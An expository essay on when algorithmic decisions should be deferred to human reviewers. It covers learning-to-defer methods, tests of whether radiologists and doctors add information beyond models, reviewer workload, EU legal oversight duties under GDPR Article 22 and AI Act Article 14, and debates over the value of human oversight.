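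| Algorithm alone | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Manager, following advice only on unconventional careers | 45 | 37.5 | 82.5 |

If the manager received a recommendation for every applicant and always followed it, the total would be 75. Withholding recommendations about the conventional applicants raises the total to 82.5, because the manager judges those applicants better than the algorithm does. In this example the algorithm helps only with the unusual applicants, but the best division of work depends on where the manager and the algorithm each make mistakes.

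McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which participants made 25 hiring decisions for an imaginary company. They randomly varied which algorithm produced the recommendations. The most successful one was designed for people who follow advice mainly when they are unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than either people without help or the best algorithm alone.

This is one of the clearer successes for people and algorithms working together, but the task was hypothetical and did not examine rare applicants separately. The method also requires developers to know, or make good assumptions about, where people make mistakes and when they will take advice. An employer can learn this from past decisions for common kinds of applicant, but hardly at all for very rare ones.

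## Methods and legal duties that send uncertain cases to people

In most of the experiments that combined people with AI, a person saw the machine's output for every case. An organisation can instead let the machine decide most cases alone and send the rest to a person, which computer scientists call deferral. European law also requires human involvement in some automated decisions, whether or not they are difficult for the machine.

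### When to defer

Let m be the probability that the model is wrong about a case and h the probability that the reviewer is wrong. If a mistake costs L and a review costs c, passing the case to the reviewer lowers the expected cost when

m × L > c + h × L

This is the same as m − h > c/L. If a mistake costs a lender $1,000 and a review costs $50, the reviewer's chance of error must be more than 5 percentage points below the model's.

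A simpler rule defers every case where the model's confidence is below a cut-off. This rule uses m but ignores h, so it can waste reviewers' time. In an invented example, a model is confident about 900 of 1,000 loan applicants and equally unsure about the other 100. Of those 100, 80 have salaries and middling records, and whether they repay depends mostly on luck. The other 20 are self-employed, and a loan officer can learn more about them by reading their accounts.

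| Applicants | Number | Model wrong | Reviewer wrong | Cost if model decides | Cost if reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 900 | 4% | 6% | $36,000 | $99,000 |
| Salaried, middling record | 80 | 40% | 48% | $32,000 | $42,400 |
| Self-employed | 20 | 40% | 15% | $8,000 | $4,000 |

If the model decides every case, the total cost is $76,000. Deferring all 100 uncertain cases raises it to $82,400, because the reviewer gets about 41% of them wrong and the model 40%. Deferring only the self-employed applicants lowers it to $72,000, but a confidence cut-off can't single them out, because the model is equally unsure about both groups. Gans's user, who can see where a model is unreliable, would also need to know where the reviewer is better.

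Learning to defer is a method that models the reviewer as well as the case. Developers train the system on past cases for which they have both the reviewer's decision and the true outcome, so that it can send each case to whoever is likely to decide it with the lower penalty. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a test on degraded photographs of ten kinds of object. The researchers used real people's labels to simulate three experts, each knowledgeable about only four of the ten kinds, and set the penalty for a consultation at 5% of the penalty for a mistake. The system learned to send images to suitable experts, so the experts it consulted were substantially more accurate than those consulted under a competing method.

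A system like this needs many examples of each reviewer's work. If a loan officer is wrong about 15% of self-employed applicants but has judged only 20 of them, the estimate of that error rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points. If the officer has seen a kind of applicant only once, the system has almost nothing to learn from. Reviewers also change over time and get busy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) address these problems.

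Another approach, described in Cooper's *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), combines models trained on different samples into a system that abstains when they disagree too much. If a court required a self-consistency of at least 0.75, the system would abstain whenever 15 or more of 101 models differed from the majority. Cooper connects this arbitrariness with legal rules on due process. A defendant could reasonably object to being detained because the developers happened to draw one training sample rather than another.

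Abstention can create a lot of work for people. In the study of COMPAS data described earlier, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, so if a court used those models and that threshold, judges would have to decide about half the cases themselves. Many of those defendants would be close to the cut-off because their risk is moderate, and judges often disagree about such people too.

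### Testing whether experts add information

Before deferring cases to experts, an organisation can test whether the experts know anything that its models do not. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start from an ideal test. If two patients have identical X-rays and a doctor can tell better than chance which of them is ill, the doctor must have information that the X-ray lacks. Identical X-rays practically never occur, so the researchers look for groups of patients whom no model in a chosen set can usefully tell apart. In such a group, every model's prediction f(X) has almost no covariance with the outcome Y:

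|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. They then check whether the expert's judgement, Ŷ, still varies with the outcome inside the group. If it does, adjusting the prediction for the expert's opinion lowers the squared error, compared with giving everyone in the group the same probability, by

Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ)

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 500 chest X-rays that eight leading models and three radiologists had checked for atelectasis, the collapse of part or all of a lung. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the truth. Overall, the three radiologists and the models did about equally well. But all eight models answered "yes" for the same 148 patients, 29.6% of the total, and the radiologists could pick out some of those who did not have the condition. The published percentages imply these numbers:

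| Who decides | Patients with atelectasis identified (of 106) | Patients without it identified (of 42) | Total correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every model on these patients. They measured performance by correlation, which is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer. Two radiologists gave only slightly more correct answers than the models, and the third gave fewer. If a hospital let the first radiologist decide these cases, it would avoid 18 false alarms but miss 17 patients who had the condition.

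The radiologist's opinion is more useful as evidence than as a final decision. About 72% of the group had atelectasis, including 79% of the patients whom the first radiologist called ill and 49% of the others. Using those two figures as risk estimates, instead of 72% for everyone, would lower the average Brier score from 0.203 to 0.187. It may therefore be better to use an expert's opinion as an input to the prediction than to let the expert decide.

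The comparison used the models' yes-or-no answers, and their underlying scores might have separated some of these patients. The radiologists may also have agreed with the panel partly because radiologists share habits. The results were similar for two other lung conditions and statistically unclear for two more. Still, a method that defers to a person only when models disagree would not have sent any of these 148 patients to a radiologist, because all eight models agreed about them.

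Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, ran a similar test using doctors' decisions on whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital in that time. By this standard, doctors were right in 55% of cases. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a formula with nine inputs, would have been right in 60%. Doctors admitted 99% of the serious cases, and the score rule would have admitted 98%.

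The doctors' decisions nevertheless contained information that the formula lacked. The researchers sorted patients into seven groups so that no small decision tree could usefully distinguish between patients in the same group, and the doctors' decisions were still correlated with outcomes within these groups. Part of that correlation could arise because patients in hospital are more likely to receive urgent treatment, although a different specialist usually decided on the treatment. In a test on 724 patients, adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which may be due to chance.

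The hospital could still use the groups to decide where it needs a doctor's judgement. Under one policy, doctors would decide the cases in one of the seven groups, and the hospital would apply a rule to the other 86% of cases. With about 42% of patients having a serious outcome, this policy would avoid roughly 136 unnecessary admissions per 1,000 patients but send home about 10 more seriously ill people than the doctors did. It would catch 97.4% of serious cases, less than the 99% expected under clinical guidelines. Whether to adopt it depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary admission.

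*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of this test, treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient for a good combined system, because an organisation must still find a way to use what its experts know.

### Confident mistakes

Deferring a model's low-confidence cases to people works only if its confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. The rare-disease system in *One Score, Two Decisions* got about 91 of its 478 highest-confidence cases wrong, and a hospital that deferred only the lower-confidence cases would have sent none of those errors to a doctor.

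RareLens was built to recognise when a patient might have a rare disease, and it did this better than physicians, but it still missed about 80 of the 371 patients who had one. Recognising a rare disease from its description is also easier than recognising a case unlike anything in the training data.

Even a perfectly calibrated model cannot flag a case because of a fact that is missing from its inputs. Suppose a 24-year-old defendant has an ordinary record and a one-way ticket abroad. If the inputs leave out the ticket, the defendant looks like thousands of others, and a confident prediction is justified. A judge will review the case only if someone who knows about the ticket can ask for a review. Organisations that use deferral therefore need a way for lawyers, nurses or applicants to request review of cases that the model has not flagged as uncertain.

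Organisations can also check a random sample of the model's confident decisions. If a bank examines 300 of them and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%, provided its staff would recognise a mistake. Even with an error rate that low, the model could still be wrong about every applicant of some very rare type.

An algorithm's confidence can also differ between groups. Computer scientists writing in The Conversation note that many facial-analysis systems are less confident about women and people with darker skin. In their own method, the algorithm passes to people the decisions that would make it less accurate for a protected group. They acknowledge that this concentrates the potential for bias in the cases that people decide. Members of that group may be more likely to face a slower and less consistent decision, and they benefit only if the reviewers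 are fairer or more accurate than the algorithm.

### What deferral does to reviewers

A reviewer who receives only difficult cases will make more mistakes than one who receives a normal mix. In the lending example, the reviewer misjudges 6% of clear cases and 41% of uncertain ones. A lender that relied on the 6% figure would greatly overestimate the benefit of deferral, so it needs to measure its reviewers' error rate on the kinds of cases they will receive.

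People can also lose skills they no longer practise. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times. A lender could likewise give its reviewers some routine applications, but each clear case costs $110 when a reviewer decides it and $40 when the model does. Fifty practice cases would therefore cost an extra $3,500, nearly all of the $4,000 the lender saves by deferring the self-employed applicants.

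Time pressure can also reduce the benefit of review. Suppose a model is wrong about 25% of its uncertain cases, and a reviewer is wrong about 15% of them when given ten minutes per case but 22% when given five. Reviewing 100 cases at the slower pace would prevent ten mistakes, while reviewing 200 in the same total time would prevent only six. The column also describes an eight-month study at an American technology company, in which generative AI brought a surge in productivity but also fatigue and weaker decision-making.

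### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

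This right can bring cases to a reviewer that a confident model would never defer, because a rejected applicant may know the unusual fact that the model lacks. Suppose a bank's model rejects 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. If 60% of the wrongly rejected and 10% of the others ask for a review, the bank receives 125 requests. Mistakes make up 24% of these requests, compared with 5% of all rejections. But applicants have no reason to contest a loan they should not have received, so these reviews correct only wrongful rejections.

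Article 22 still applies in its existing form, but it may change. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, warns in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the member states have agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own.

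The EU's Platform Work Directive provides for human oversight and human review of automated decisions about people who work through digital platforms. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, argues that weakening the GDPR would leave those protections in place but could make it harder for workers to get the evidence they need to use them.

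Article 14 of the EU's AI Act places a duty on organisations rather than giving individuals a right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the article requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system. Article 14 also lists automation bias as a danger.

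The duty does not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
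|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | Full compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A public agency that already uses a risk score may therefore have until August 2030 to provide the oversight that Article 14 requires.

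### Green's criticism and the replies

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green argued that rules of this kind assume people can oversee algorithms, when studies do not find that they can. Such a rule can even do harm if it lets a government justify adopting a poor algorithm by pointing to a safeguard that does not work. Much of the evidence already described supports Green. Most bail judges made worse decisions than the formula they could override, and participants in the Zurich experiment made smaller corrections to the worst recommendations than to the others.

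Gaube and colleagues accept that overseers can miss errors, add their own and create an illusion of control. But they argue that oversight involves more than checking individual outputs. In a hospital that uses AI to detect bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist may correct a single report, while other staff look for a decline in the system's accuracy over months. A compliance officer can then require the developers to retrain the system. The case for this broader oversight is stronger than the case for checking individual outputs, because people have found important faults by looking at many cases together. Researchers found such a fault in the health-care algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness, and a routine comparison with official figures would have exposed the errors in Google Flu Trends.

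They also distinguish between taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Most of the experiments tested the last, which is the most demanding. A driver who takes over when a car's software shuts down must be alert, which the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash was not, but does not need to drive better than the software did.

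These replies show that Green's criticism applies more strongly to some forms of oversight than to others. They do not show that a typical organisation will provide the better forms, and Gaube and colleagues propose a design for oversight but do not test it. Under their definition, oversight works if it makes harm less likely or less severe. An agency could test this by randomly assigning some cases to the algorithm alone and others to the algorithm with an overseer, then comparing the results. Nothing in the replies conflicts with Green's view that agencies should produce evidence that their oversight works before they rely on it.

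### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some people would want a human decision even if the formula were more accurate. In *State v. Loomis*, a defendant in Wisconsin objected that the risk score used at sentencing was based on other people's reoffending rather than on data about him. The state's supreme court rejected the argument and held that the score merely gave the judge "more complete information".

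In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi argue that automation pushes decisions towards facts that are easy to count, and that databases record what people did but not why. At a hearing, a defendant can explain that he missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere. Even if the explanation doesn't change the decision, he has had a chance to answer the case against him. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang and colleagues similarly object that people often have no effective way to contest decisions based on predictions about them.

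Solove and Matsumi also argue that decisions about people require moral judgements that machines cannot yet make. This claim is weaker now that language models can discuss moral considerations at length, but being able to weigh values does not give a machine the authority to choose them. A legislature can make some of these choices in advance, but it cannot foresee every reason for mercy. Solove and Matsumi warn, however, that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so their argument better supports having a person make the decision from the start than having a person approve a score at the end.

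Another reason to involve a person is responsibility, because the people affected can demand an explanation from an official and try to have that official removed. But a reviewer can also take the blame for a failure of the whole system. The column in The Straits Times cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this, "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Holding reviewers responsible is fair only if they have the time, information and power to decide differently.

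The most serious objection to individual hearings is that judges disagree. Solove and Matsumi acknowledge that Sunstein defends algorithms partly because they "prevent unequal treatment". Magistrates in Harris County, for example, often decided similar cases differently. A defendant jailed after a careful hearing has little reason to feel fairly treated if another magistrate would have released him. Retraining a formula can also change its predictions, but a finished formula at least treats defendants with the same recorded facts alike.

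Courts could keep the hearing and still reduce disagreement between judges. A judge could listen to the defendant, establish and record the facts, and then follow a common rule about how those facts should affect the decision. If one defendant's missed court date does not count against him because he was in custody elsewhere, the same explanation should excuse the next defendant, whichever judge hears it.
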